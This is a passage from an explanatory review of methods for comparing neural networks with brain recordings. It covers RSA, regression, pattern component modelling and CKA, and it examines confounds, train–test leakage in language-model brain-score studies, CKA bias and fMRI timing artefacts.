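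For example, suppose that colour has variance 10 and shape has variance 1 in network A, that these variances are reversed in network B, and that people judge mainly by shape. Fitting A to human judgements shrinks colour and stretches shape, so A's simulated judgements depend mainly on shape. In the recovery test, the fit starts again from A's original activity, and the penalty discourages large changes to it. Network B already varies mainly in shape, so with limited data it can predict A's simulated judgements better than A does.

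Fitting also made the networks more alike. The correlations between different networks' RDMs were typically between 0.2 and 0.5 before fitting and much higher afterwards.

The other property was effective dimensionality after fitting, which ranged from 16 for the CLIP ResNet-50 to 218 for EfficientNet B7. Networks with higher values were harder to recover, plausibly because a network with more directions to adjust needs more judgements to estimate them all. Fitting lowered effective dimensionality in 19 of the 20 networks, so the level after fitting mattered rather than an increase.

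The evidence for dimensionality is weaker than the evidence for changes in geometry. Both results are correlations across only 20 networks. When Avitan and Golan replaced effective dimensionality with an estimate based on distances between neighbouring patterns, dimensionality no longer had a significant effect, but the change in geometry still did.

### Which method works best depends on how the responses arise

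Gao and colleagues compared regression and RSA on a simpler problem with two candidates, so guessing would be right half the time. The true model had 20 features. The rival shared most of them, but the researchers had replaced some with new features that kept the same pattern of correlations. The simulated response to each stimulus was a single number, such as a reaction time. They generated it in three ways:

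- *Direct-linear*: the response is a weighted sum of ten of the features, plus noise.
- *Geometry-linear*: the researchers first compute the correlation distances between all the stimuli. They then use multidimensional scaling, which arranges the stimuli as points whose distances match these as closely as possible. The response is proportional to each point's position along the first axis, plus noise.
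- *Geometry-sigmoid*: the response depends on the same position, but through an S-shaped curve that flattens out at extreme values.

The table shows how often each method chose the true model, as a percentage of 1,000 simulations with 200 stimuli and five replaced features. Both versions of RSA use correlation distance for the features but compare the RDMs differently.

| How the responses arise | Regression | RSA, Pearson | RSA, Spearman |
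|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-linear | 94.2% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| Geometry-linear | 97.1% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Geometry-sigmoid | 95.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% |

Regression did best when the responses were weighted sums of features, but it was significantly better only than RSA with Spearman correlation. Both versions of RSA did significantly better than regression in the sigmoid case. In the geometry-linear case the differences were not significant, but every score was close to the maximum. With only 100 stimuli, RSA with Pearson correlation picked out the right model 95.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% for regression.

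RSA's advantage depended on using the right distance. With Euclidean distance and Pearson correlation, its accuracy was only 85.4% in the geometry-linear case and 83.4% in the sigmoid case. This is expected, because the researchers had used correlation distance to generate the responses. A method tends to do well when its assumptions match how the data were generated, and researchers do not know how a real brain generates its responses.

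Preprocessing also affected the methods differently. Replacing the features with all their principal components is a rotation, so it changed nothing for regression or for RSA with Euclidean distance. It helped RSA with correlation distance in the direct-linear case and hurt it in the other two. *Whitening* also rescales every component to variance 1. This doesn't affect regression without a penalty, but RSA became less accurate in all three cases, and with Euclidean distance its accuracy fell almost to chance in the geometry-linear case. Whitening makes small and large components count equally in the distances, so a strong signal behind the responses no longer stands out.

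RSA was also sensitive to features that had no effect on the response. When Gao and colleagues raised the correlations among ten such features from 0.2 to 0.8 in the direct-linear case, RSA with Pearson correlation fell from 91.6% to 76.1%. Regression barely changed, because it can give irrelevant features weights near zero. Adding 40 independent irrelevant features raised RSA to 98.5% and lowered regression to 90.0%.

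### Brain-like recordings and a third method

In another set of simulations, Gao and colleagues generated responses in 121 voxels over three scanner runs and included *pattern component modelling* (PCM). PCM starts from how the activity patterns for different stimuli should covary if a set of features is correct. If X is the centred table of p features, the predicted covariance between stimuli is

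θXXᵀ/p + σ²I

where θ sets the strength of the signal and σ² is the noise variance. PCM finds the values of θ and σ² that make the recorded responses most probable, and the logarithm of that probability is the model's score. Here the rival differed from the true model in only one feature, and RSA used correlation distance and Pearson correlation.

| Noise in neighbouring voxels | Stimuli | Regression | RSA | PCM |
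|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 200 | 92.3% | 91.4% | 94.7% |
| Correlated | 200 | 86.5% | 88.2% | 98.4% |
| Correlated | 100 | 69.4% | 72.7% | 88.7% |

PCM had a clear advantage when voxels shared noise, as they usually do in fMRI. This may be partly because the researchers gave it an estimate of the noise covariance from 600 extra noise-only measurements, which regression and this version of RSA did not use. But RSA with crossnobis distances used the same estimate and still chose the correct model only 66.5% of the time with 200 stimuli and correlated noise. That was better than the 59.8% for ordinary squared Euclidean distance, but far below the 88.2% for correlation distance.

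Gao and colleagues also tried regression and RSA on real data, the times people take to recognise 4,026 English words. Word frequency was already known to predict these times well, so a model based on frequency should beat one based on emotional associations, and it did with every method. In random samples of 50 words, the frequency model won 99.0% of the time with regression and 98.2% with RSA using Euclidean distance, but only 72.8% with RSA using correlation distance. This reverses the order of the two distances in the geometry-based simulations, perhaps because correlation distance discards how frequent a word is overall.

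### Telling cortical areas apart without fitting

Results from real recordings are more favourable to RSA. Schütt and colleagues treated cortical areas as the candidate models. They drew small datasets from one area's recordings, then tested whether RSA without fitted weights could identify the area from its RDM. One dataset contained fMRI responses from five people who each saw 50 images 35 times. The results suggested that RSA could distinguish the areas with at least 30 images and 16 runs. In recordings from six visual areas in mice, each area's RDM was similar across animals and different from those of the other areas. RSA could identify these areas reliably when it used all the data.

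These tests include noise and individual differences that are hard to simulate. But the correct candidate was an average RDM from the same brain area, so it was probably much closer to the data than any artificial network would be.

Schütt and colleagues also generated realistic fMRI data from one layer of AlexNet at a time and tested every layer as a candidate model of the data. They simulated each voxel as a local average of units, varied the voxels between simulated people, and added noise and the slow blood response. A wrong layer scored significantly higher than the true one in only about 1.5% of cases, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. A wrong layer could score higher more often by a margin too small to be statistically significant.

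### How much fitting to allow

If fitting makes models harder to tell apart, one option is to fit less. Avitan and Golan compared fits that allowed W different amounts of freedom. The table shows how accurately the 20 networks predicted the real human judgements. Guessing would give 33% accuracy.

| What the fit can change | Average accuracy | Worst to best network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 37–54% |
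| The weight of each unit | 49% | 40–56% |
| Units combined into 30 weighted sums | 56% | 51–59% |
| Units combined in any linear way | 55% | 51–60% |

Average accuracy rises by 12 percentage points from no fitting to the most flexible fit, but the gap between the worst and best networks shrinks from 17 points to 9. Recovery accuracy in the simulations also fell as the fits became more flexible. The most flexible fits therefore predict people's judgements well but are worse at identifying the right network.

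The same trade-off helps explain why fitting weights before RSA did not reliably help Gao and colleagues identify the right features. With 200 stimuli and little noise, fitting raised the true model's correlation with the held-out data from 0.367 to 0.616. But it also raised the rival model's from 0.333 to 0.585, so the gap shrank slightly. When there was more noise and voxels shared it, fitting lowered the rate of correct choices from 72.8% to 67.6%.

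However, the comparison by Avitan and Golan favours inflexible methods in one respect. Whenever they restricted the fit, they applied the same restriction to the network that generated the data. So with no fitting, the correct candidate was identical to the model that produced the judgements. A brain is unlikely to match any network this exactly, so a method without fitting could reject a network that has the right features.

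Schütt and colleagues found an error of this kind when they treated the way voxels average nearby activity as unknown. Some fixed models used the wrong averaging, and RSA then systematically chose the wrong layer of AlexNet. A limited amount of fitting helped, as long as the options included a good approximation to the true averaging. One successful version fitted only four non-negative weights, one for each RDM representing an extreme form of averaging. By comparison, the most flexible fit to the odd-one-out judgements has more than a million weights for a layer of 1,024 units.

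## What can raise a score without any shared computation?

A network's score can rise for reasons unrelated to how it computes. Noise inflates measured distances, and a network with many dimensions gives a regression more features to fit with. The choice and number of stimuli, the split between training and test data, and the timing of the experiment can also raise scores.

### Features that vary together in the stimuli

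Suppose one system represents how glossy objects are, another represents their shape, and an experimenter shows both balloons, light bulbs and dogs. Balloons and light bulbs are glossy and round, and dogs are neither. Each system responds similarly to balloons and light bulbs and differently to dogs, so the two RDMs agree even though the systems represent different features. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls this a *mimic effect*.

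Such agreement can disappear when the stimuli change. Dujmović and colleagues show this with stimuli that each have two properties and so can be plotted as points in a plane. The similarity of two stimuli depends on the distance between their points in one system, and on the angle between the points as seen from the origin in the other. Each set of stimuli forms two clusters.

| Categories shown | Distance between cluster centres | Angle between cluster centres |
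|---|---|---|
| Birds and bicycles | 9.9 | 76° |
| Dogs and aeroplanes | 9.9 | 0° |

Both systems separate birds from bicycles, so their similarity matrices correlate strongly for these stimuli. The correlation is low for dogs and aeroplanes, because only the system that uses distance separates them.

The team then tested whether a feature of no biological interest could match a real brain. They used Brain-Score's recordings from macaque IT, which cover 3,200 images of objects in eight categories. They added a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels to every image and positioned it by category, so that categories with similar activity patterns in IT had patches close together. Networks trained on these images learned to rely entirely on the patch, and their accuracy was around chance without it.

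When the patches were present, these networks matched the RDM of IT as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did. The supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, gives a p-value of 0.38 for the difference. The score was significantly lower when the positions of the patches were unrelated to the RDM of IT, and also low when the images had no patches.

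The monkeys never saw the patches, which the researchers had placed using the monkeys' data. The experiment therefore shows that an unrelated feature can produce a high score, but not that this has happened in published comparisons.

In another experiment, the team gave each of six categories a single telltale pixel as a confound. They arranged the pixels by the categories' natural hierarchy instead of by brain data, with those for people and animals far from those for inanimate objects. Networks that relied on these pixels matched human IT as well as ordinary networks did, but the score was significantly lower when the pixels were placed randomly. Many properties of photographs follow a similar hierarchy. For example, cats resemble dogs more than they resemble ships in shape, colour and texture, so any of these properties could produce a match.

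Held-out images contain such a confound too, so testing on them doesn't detect it. Researchers can detect it by changing the images, but they have to guess which feature to change. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a more general correction, which uses regression to remove the similarity of the input images from both systems' similarity matrices. The corrected scores distinguished networks with similar functions from random networks where earlier measures failed. But a small patch hardly affects the overall similarity of two photographs, so this correction would probably not remove its effect.

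The RDMs do still match for the stimuli in the experiment. Some philosophers hold that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations, and on that view two systems with the same RDM represent the stimuli alike. Fodor and Lepore objected with an example in which one person represents dogs as small in size and medium in speed, and another represents them as low in usefulness and medium in furriness. Dogs occupy the same position in both people's representations, but the positions mean different things. Even if this objection fails, the match may not extend to other stimuli.

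### The dispute over vision benchmarks

Bowers and colleagues made a broader criticism in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They considered the claim that deep networks are the best models of human vision because they classify images accurately and predict both people's errors and brain activity. They argue that this evidence rarely comes from experiments that test which features are responsible for the success. For instance, a network that relies on texture might predict brain responses to shape because texture and shape vary together in photographs.

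Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, ran a controlled experiment with the macaque IT data. The images show objects on random backgrounds, so the researchers could test whether the backgrounds, and not only the objects, contribute to a network's predictions. They concluded that how well a network predicts IT activity is not a good measure of how closely it resembles IT.

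Doerig and colleagues (2023) defend networks as a way to express theories of the brain in a form that experiments can falsify. Researchers can also vary a network's architecture or learning rule to see which properties matter. On this view, one network's failure is a reason to try another, not to abandon networks as models. But this defence doesn't answer the objection about confounds, because a high score supports one theory over another only if the other theory predicts a lower score.

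### Test data that resemble the training data

Test data that are not independent of the training data can also raise a score. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. The best was GPT2-XL, which is trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. On one set it accounted for all of the explainable variance, and the researchers took this as evidence that the brain may also be optimised to predict the next word.

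Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, concentrating on two fMRI experiments in which people read passages of three or four sentences, with one scan for each sentence. The 2021 study had shuffled the sentences before splitting them into training and test sets, so sentences from one passage could end up in both. fMRI signals change slowly, so responses to neighbouring sentences are similar whatever the sentences mean. If a voxel's responses to the second and fourth sentences of a passage are both 6, a regression that only identifies the passage can predict a response close to 6 for the third.

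Feghhi and colleagues measured how much this helps by building a model with no information about the words. Its features record only which passage each scan belongs to and which scans are close together in time. With shuffled splits, it predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. It also accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 63% in the second.

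Contiguous splits solve this problem by keeping each passage entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Switching to them reversed the conclusion about which layers of GPT2-XL best match the brain. The middle layers scored worst with shuffled splits and best with contiguous ones. Across layers, scores from the two kinds of split correlated at −0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second.

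The other two sets of recordings were also affected. In recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain, the model without words accounted for 57% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained with shuffled splits. In fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, GPT2-XL predicted the responses no better than chance with contiguous splits.

### How much simple variables explain

Preventing leakage does not show what the remaining score reflects. Feghhi and colleagues therefore compared GPT2-XL with simpler features, using contiguous splits. They calculated the share of its score that the simpler features account for as

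1 − (R² of both together − R² of the simpler features) / R² of GPT2-XL

For example, if GPT2-XL explains 4% of the variance, the simpler features explain 3% and together they explain 4.5%, then GPT2-XL adds 1.5 percentage points to what the simpler features explain. The simpler features account for 1 − 1.5/4, or 62.5%, of GPT2-XL's score. Ordinary ridge regression can give too little weight to a small group of features when it is combined with a large one, so the team gave each group its own penalty.

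Each row in the table adds a group of features to those in the rows above it. A *static word embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a word and is the same in every context. *Word senses* are the different meanings of a word, such as "mouse" meaning the animal or the computer device.

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
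| Static word embeddings | 81% | 90% |
| Word senses | 86% | 93% |
| Sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

These are shares of a small total. GPT2-XL explained only 3.2% of the variance in the first experiment and 3.7% in the second, with no correction for noise. In the electrode recordings, a word's position in its sentence alone accounted for 82% of GPT2-XL's score.

Sentence length and position have little to do with how a language model processes meaning, but word embeddings contain information about what words mean. A reader has to know this too, so a brain and a language model may both represent word meaning. The similarity could therefore be real, even though the table shows that most of GPT2-XL's score does not require the model to combine words in context, which is the ability that sets it apart from a list of word meanings.

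Earlier studies had found that transformers with random weights also predict brain activity, but in the two reading experiments, sentence length and position accounted for 98% and 100% of the untrained GPT2-XL's score. This makes it harder to defend some researchers' suggestion that the architecture itself makes a network's computations more brain-like.

Feghhi and colleagues also explain how an untrained network can represent these variables. Its activation function gives the units a positive average response, so responses summed over all the words are larger for longer sentences. The network adds a distinct pattern to its input at each position in the text, so sentences at the same position in different passages produce similar activity. An untrained network can therefore predict brain activity without having learned anything about language.

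### Which results hold in larger datasets

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues extended this work in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, first released as a preprint in 2025. They could not reproduce several of the main results from 2021 when they used contiguous splits and ridge regression. Models that read only from left to right no longer predicted brain activity better than other language models, and models that were better at predicting the next word did not reliably get higher brain scores. A model based on position and *word rate* (how many words occur in a given time) did as well as GPT2-XL on two of the three datasets. With static word embeddings added, it accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained.

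Nastase, a neuroscientist who also compares language models with brains, reviewed the preprint in *Open reviews* (2025). He agreed that shuffled splits had undermined important results, but warned readers not to dismiss the whole field. In a spot check, he found many studies that had used contiguous splits or separate test stories, though he acknowledged choosing studies he knew. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* lists eight studies that used shuffled splits, only one of which clearly stated this.

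Nastase also argued that the three datasets were small and unusual. Each came from five to ten people, and some of the material was isolated sentences. The main analyses covered only brain areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. If such an area responds strongly to every sentence, its activity varies little between sentences, which leaves little for a language model to predict. Nastase also found a possible leak in the critics' own method, because the preprint standardised its features across the whole dataset before splitting the data.

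The link between next-word prediction and brain scores appears in larger datasets, so the failure to reproduce it in the 2021 data doesn't refute it. Nastase cites a 2022 study by Caucheteux and King, who found the link in fMRI recordings from 100 people and in magnetic recordings of brain activity from 95. Antonello and Huth (2024) also found it in people who had each listened to five hours of stories, but they proposed a different explanation, that models good at predicting words also learn features useful for many other purposes. The link therefore doesn't establish that the brain predicts words the way a language model does.

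Two papers from 2026 support a similar distinction between the correlation and its explanation. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) found that correlations between language models and fMRI data persisted after dimensionality reduction and with different similarity measures. The correlations were also specific to models trained on human language, which would be surprising if high dimensionality alone produced them.

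*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that transformers predicted brain activity while people listened to stories in Mandarin, English or French. But the changes in score from layer to layer followed neither *surprisal* (how unexpected each word is) nor the dimensionality of the activity. The paper concludes that the match is more robust than researchers had thought, but less informative about shared computation.

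### Too few stimuli for the number of units

CKA can give a high score to two systems that have nothing in common. It compares matrices of inner products between patterns, and each diagonal entry is a pattern's inner product with itself, which is always positive. If there are many units and few stimuli, unrelated patterns are nearly at right angles, so the diagonal entries are much larger than the others. Both matrices are then close to multiples of the identity matrix, so the score is high whatever the systems represent.

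For two independent tables of random numbers, each with n stimuli and p units, the expected score is approximately

CKA ≈ p / (n + p)

With 100 stimuli, the score is about 0.5 for 100 units and 0.9 for 900. Two random tables the size of the network tables in the film-clip comparison, with 102 stimuli and 5,919 columns, would score 0.98. That comparison used RSA and regression, so this bias did not affect it. Real units are correlated, so effective dimensionality replaces p in the formula. With an effective dimensionality of 30 and 102 stimuli, two unrelated systems would score 0.23.

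*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that changing the ratio of stimuli to units can drive the CKA score for independent random data to its maximum. In the same paper, shuffling real neural recordings so that the responses no longer matched the stimuli hardly changed the ordinary CKA score.

A debiased version of CKA corrects this by leaving out the diagonal and adjusting the centring to match. In the neural recordings, only this version showed a positive match that depended on the stimuli. Ordinary CKA differed between real and shuffled data only where debiased CKA also detected a match. An old score from ordinary CKA may therefore contain some evidence of similarity, but a researcher has to compare it with the score for shuffled data to know how much. RSA with Pearson correlation avoids this particular bias because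 it already leaves out the diagonal.

Recording too few neurons lowers the score. Suppose two identical regions each have equal numbers of neurons for colour and shape, and an experimenter records one neuron from each region. Half the time the two neurons represent the same feature and CKA is 1. Otherwise they represent different features and it is 0. The average is 0.5, although the true score is 1. Correcting only for the number of stimuli can therefore make two systems look less similar than they are. The method that Chun and colleagues proposed in 2025 addresses both biases.

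### Similarity created by the timing of a scan

Cai and colleagues found that the regression that separates overlapping fMRI responses can create false structure in a similarity matrix. If noise makes the estimate for one stimulus too high, the estimate for a stimulus with an overlapping response tends to be too low, because the two must add up to the measured signal.

Suppose stimuli A and B are shown close together in time, so that their predicted blood responses have a normalised inner product of 0.5, and C is shown much later. All three evoke the same activity pattern, and the estimate for C has a noise variance of 1 in each voxel. Least-squares regression then gives the estimates for A and B a noise variance of 1.33 each and a covariance of −0.67. Per voxel, the expected squared distance is 1.33 + 1.33 + 2 × 0.67 = 4 between A and B, but only 2.33 between either of them and C. A and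 B therefore seem to be the most different pair solely because of when they were shown. If the noise drifts slowly, neighbouring stimuli can instead share the same error and seem too similar.

If everyone sees the stimuli in the same order, the false structure created by that order appears in every person's RDM. Averaging over people doesn't remove it, and the agreement between people makes it look real. A network could then score well if its features also followed the order of presentation, as features for sentence position do.

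According to Dujmović and colleagues, careful task design and analysis can address these biases. Researchers can give each person a different random order, so that the false structure varies between people. They can also use distances cross-validated across separate runs. But if the order is always the same and the researcher has assumed the wrong shape for the blood response, part of the response to A will enter the estimate for B in every run. Cross-validation can't remove an error that repeats in every run, so the order needs to change between runs too. A similarity that persists across different orders is unlikely to come from the timing.

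Dujmović and colleagues also cite Henriksson and colleagues, who reported that two brain regions recorded during the same trial share fluctuations unrelated to the stimulus, which inflate the similarity between their RDMs. A network does not share these fluctuations, so its similarity to a brain region is not inflated in this way. Comparing brain regions across separate trials removes the inflation.

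## Why do very different networks match real brains about equally well?

Networks with quite different designs often get similar scores when researchers compare them with the same brain data. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* (2021) tested nine networks and reached the conclusion in its title. Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones, and reweighting their features to fit the brain data improved the match by a further 124%.

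Conwell, Prince and colleagues published a much-cited comparison of neural networks with the brain in 2024. As Höfling and colleagues summarise it, networks with very different architectures matched the brain about equally well, and the variety of images a network was trained on had the most consistent effect on its score.

The scores that Höfling and colleagues report for their own 47 networks suggest how large that effect can be. Twenty-six of them were based on ResNet-50 and trained on the same 4 million pictures of indoor scenes, each for a different task. All 26 matched the brain less well than the other networks did. The table compares one of the 26 with two other ResNet-50s in V4. A value of 100% means that a network's RSA score equals the average score between two people.

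| Training images | Training task | RSA score in V4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million indoor scenes | Recognise objects | 13% |
| 1.2 million varied photographs (ImageNet) | Recognise objects | 42% |
| 400 million images with captions (CLIP) | Match images to captions | 43% |

The indoor scenes outnumber the ImageNet photographs three to one, so the number of images can't explain the first gap. But the networks differ in other details of their training, so this is not a controlled comparison.

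In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel and Szafraniec (2025) had more control because they trained one family of networks, DINOv3, from scratch. They varied the size of the network, the amount of training and the type of image (everyday photographs, satellite images or biological images), and all three affected the match with the brain. The networks came to resemble early sensory areas first and needed considerably more training to resemble prefrontal areas.

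Visual cortex is full of recurrent connections, which seem important in the brain, but a network may not need them to predict neural signals well. *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (2023) cites evidence that very deep networks without recurrent connections do this as accurately as recurrent networks, even for signals that researchers could safely attribute to feedback in the brain.

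The learning rule may not matter much either. Most networks learn by backpropagation, which sends error signals from the output back through every layer. In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) trained networks in which each level learns only from its own errors in predicting its input. They compared these networks with two standard ones, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, in seven visual regions. Their main network matched the brain significantly better in 7 of the 14 comparisons and significantly worse in none.

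But two versions that subtracted each prediction from the incoming signal, as in older theories of the brain, scored significantly below the standard networks in 21 of 28 comparisons. PredNet, an earlier network built on similar principles, scored below all the trained versions in every region. Similarity scores can therefore separate poor models from good ones, though they often don't separate good models from each other.

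### Rankings that change with the measure

Small gaps between networks would matter less if every measure ranked the networks in the same order. In 2024, Soni, Srivastava and colleagues tested this across several brain datasets and many networks. *Contravariance Theory* reports that they found correlations of 0.73 between ridge regression and RSA scores, 0.67 between ridge regression and CKA scores, and 0.64 between RSA and CKA scores. RSA scores therefore accounted for only 41% of the variation in CKA scores (0.64 squared).

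According to the survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023), Soni and colleagues concluded that these inconsistencies undermine some of the field's claims. They also found that researchers often choose a measure because others use it or it is mathematically elegant, rather than because it suits the question.

The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* points out, however, that many popular measures are closely related and some are essentially identical. RSA and linear CKA, for example, are essentially identical given the right distance and centring. If they correlate at only 0.64 in practice, much of the disagreement probably comes from choices like these, which papers tend to treat as details.

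The choice of measure may be one reason why large comparisons disagree about what makes a network resemble the brain. Höfling and colleagues describe two such comparisons in addition to the one by Conwell and colleagues. Tang and colleagues used regression in 2025 and attributed high scores across the cortex to a single training objective, predicting how the world will change. Sartzetaki and colleagues used RSA in 2024 and found that video networks did best in early visual regions, while training on the meaning of scenes was key in later ones. These studies also used different networks, so the measure may not fully explain the disagreement.

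### Networks that tie, and a test that separates them

In the film-clip experiment described at the start, Höfling and colleagues compared their networks with 19 visual regions in each of ten people. The networks that came close to V-JEPA 2 included CLIP and VGGT, which was trained to work out the three-dimensional structure of a scene. These networks differ in their architecture, training images and objective.

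The researchers counted a network as tied with the best one if its average score fell inside the 95% confidence interval for the best network's average. They computed this interval by repeatedly drawing ten people at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and averaging the best network's scores each time. Most regions had several tied networks.

This rule can count networks as tied even when one consistently scores higher. Suppose the best network scores 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 in three people, and a rival scores 0.09, 0.19 and 0.29. The rival scores lower in every person, but the averages are 0.20 and 0.19, and the interval around 0.20 is wide because the people differ so much. Testing the difference within each person might therefore separate some of the tied networks, but the scores of networks with very different designs would still differ only slightly.

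Höfling and colleagues looked for a stricter test. A brain region resembles some regions more than others, and they reasoned that a good model of the region should show the same pattern of similarities. They call this list of similarities an *alignment pattern*. They compared one person's V1 with all 19 regions of another person's brain, which gives 19 scores. They then compared a single network layer with the same 19 regions and correlated the two lists of scores.

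The invented scores below, for four regions, show how this can separate two networks that tie in V1.

| Compared with | Another person's V1 | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| V2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| V4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| MST (a motion area) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Network A's scores are all half as large as the person's, so the correlation between the two patterns is 1. Network B resembles every region about equally but matches the motion area slightly better than V1, and its correlation is −0.67. The correlation ignores the overall size of the scores, so a network that resembled every region very weakly could also get a correlation of 1. The researchers therefore also required a good ordinary score.

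The patterns were highly consistent between people and differed from region to region. In six of the 19 regions, including V1, V2 and V3, they also resembled the pattern of nerve-fibre connections more than expected by chance. The connections were estimated from separate scans of 1,065 people.

No network reproduced the patterns as well as another person's brain did. Networks that had tied on RSA now differed sharply. Requiring both a top score and a top pattern match eliminated most of the candidates in most regions. V-JEPA 2, which had ranked first overall, was itself eliminated in most regions. Regression from V-JEPA 2 had predicted V1 and much later regions about equally well, even though V1 itself should not be able to predict regions that compute more complex features.

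A layer can fail this test even if it has all of a region's features. For example, a layer that contained everything in V1 plus features of whole objects would have the wrong pattern because of the extra features. It would still be a poor model of V1 on its own, but to improve a network, a researcher would need to know whether it lacks features or has extra ones.

### The same accuracy from different dimensions

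Another way to distinguish networks that match a brain region about equally well is to examine which parts of the region's response each one predicts. Nakamura and colleagues did this for early and intermediate visual cortex (V1, V2, V3 and V4) in eight people who had each seen the same 515 images at least three times.

For each region, they split the repeated presentations into two halves and used the responses in one half to predict those in the other. They recorded which directions of activity the predictions varied along, then repeated this with many random splits. They gave each direction a weight between 0 and 1, with higher weights for directions that appeared more consistently. On average, the first three directions accounted for 88.6% of the total weight.

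These directions were not simply the ones with the most variance. The region's leading principal components covered only 0.43 of the weighted reference, while predictions from other people's brains covered 0.85. The figure of 88.6% also does not mean that visual cortex has only a handful of useful dimensions. The researchers fitted each prediction on 309 images and limited the number of directions it could use. Gauthaman and colleagues used about 10,000 images per person and found reliable signal in far smaller components.

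The next step was to predict each region from a network or another person's brain, and measure how far each reference direction lay within the space of the predictions, using the squared cosine of the angle between the direction and that space. This is 1 if the direction lies entirely within the space, 0.75 if it is 30 degrees away and 0 if it is at right angles. Predictions from another person's brain scored 0.96 for the most reliable direction and 0.87 for the first ten, taking the weights into account.

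The researchers then compared 29 pairs of networks with the same architecture, one trained and one with random weights, whose prediction accuracies differed by at most 0.01. On average, the trained network was only 0.0024 more accurate, but its coverage of the reference directions was 0.149 higher. When two people's brains predicted a third with nearly equal accuracy, their coverage rarely differed by more than 0.035. The difference exceeded 0.035 in 23 of the 29 network pairs, and the trained network had the higher coverage in 21.

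Coverage measures whether the predictions vary along a direction, regardless of their accuracy along it, so a trained network could cover more of the reference and still predict some of it badly. But a researcher who saw only the accuracies would have concluded that training had made no difference to these networks.

### Strong signals that every network shares

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that different networks match brains about equally well because the same few features dominate all of them. Almost any training task will lead a network to learn simple and common features, and networks tend to represent these most strongly, as they did in the experiments with easy and hard features.

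Suppose a brain region represents one feature with variance 10 and five others with variance 1 each. A network that represents all six in the same proportions has a CKA score of 1. A second network that has the large feature but five unrelated small ones scores 100/105, or 0.95. The scores differ by only 0.05, even though the second network shares just one of the region's six features. Regression would distinguish the networks better here, because the second would explain only 10/15, or 67%, of the region's variance.

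The best evidence for this explanation comes from Chen and Bonner's *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025). They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training images, and measured how far each one recurred in other networks. The dimensions that best matched human fMRI responses were those that most networks shared. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain.

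If fewer than ten shared dimensions produce nearly the whole score, similar scores are unsurprising. A measure that favours large signals cannot show whether the rest of a network's dimensions match the brain. The shared dimensions need not be simple. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) describes it as unclear whether they reflect object categories or image properties such as edges and colours.

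Natural photographs may hide differences between networks because many features vary together in them. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* (2024) compared models of neurons in macaque V4. The models' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 on natural images and from 0.35 to 0.61 on synthetic ones, so the gap between the best and worst models grew from 0.16 to 0.26.

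### Lenient measures and noisy data

Conwell and colleagues attributed the similar scores to the measures, which they considered too flexible to tell networks apart. Regression can use a network's helpful features and ignore the rest, and in simulations this flexibility often gave the wrong network the highest score. For the film clips, the best regression scores matched or exceeded the scores from comparing two people in almost every brain region, which leaves little room to rank the networks.

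Limiting a regression to a small number of network units can reveal differences between networks. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) notes that networks with the same architecture and training images tend to predict the cortex equally well, and it applies this limit to compare them. In V2, the networks differed mainly in how much their few most predictive units could explain, while each further unit added about the same amount for all networks. An unrestricted regression hides this difference because it can make up for less predictive units by using many.

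Leniency is at most part of the answer, though, because Höfling and colleagues found that different networks also tied under a version of RSA that fitted no weights. Even the best networks scored well below the level reached by comparing two people's brains. The top V-JEPA 2 network reached 86% of that level in V6, an area involved in processing motion, but only 30% in a region of the fusiform gyrus that responds to faces. Höfling and colleagues point out that low scores are hard to interpret, since there are many more ways to resemble a brain poorly than to resemble it closely.

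Noise in the brain data makes the differences between networks' scores smaller. Suppose two networks' RDMs correlate at 0.8 and 0.6 with a region's true RDM, but noise makes up three quarters of the variance in the measured distances. Both correlations fall by half, to 0.4 and 0.3, so the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1. A gap that small can be hard to detect with data from only ten people.

Yet the film-clip data clearly separated the 26 networks trained on indoor scenes from the others, so they were not too noisy to separate networks. The alignment patterns also came from the same recordings as the tied scores. Nakamura and colleagues likewise found differences between equally accurate networks without collecting new data. More data would probably break some ties, but the existing data already contained much of the information that distinguishes these networks, and averaging the data into one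 score per region removed it.

### Do learning systems converge?

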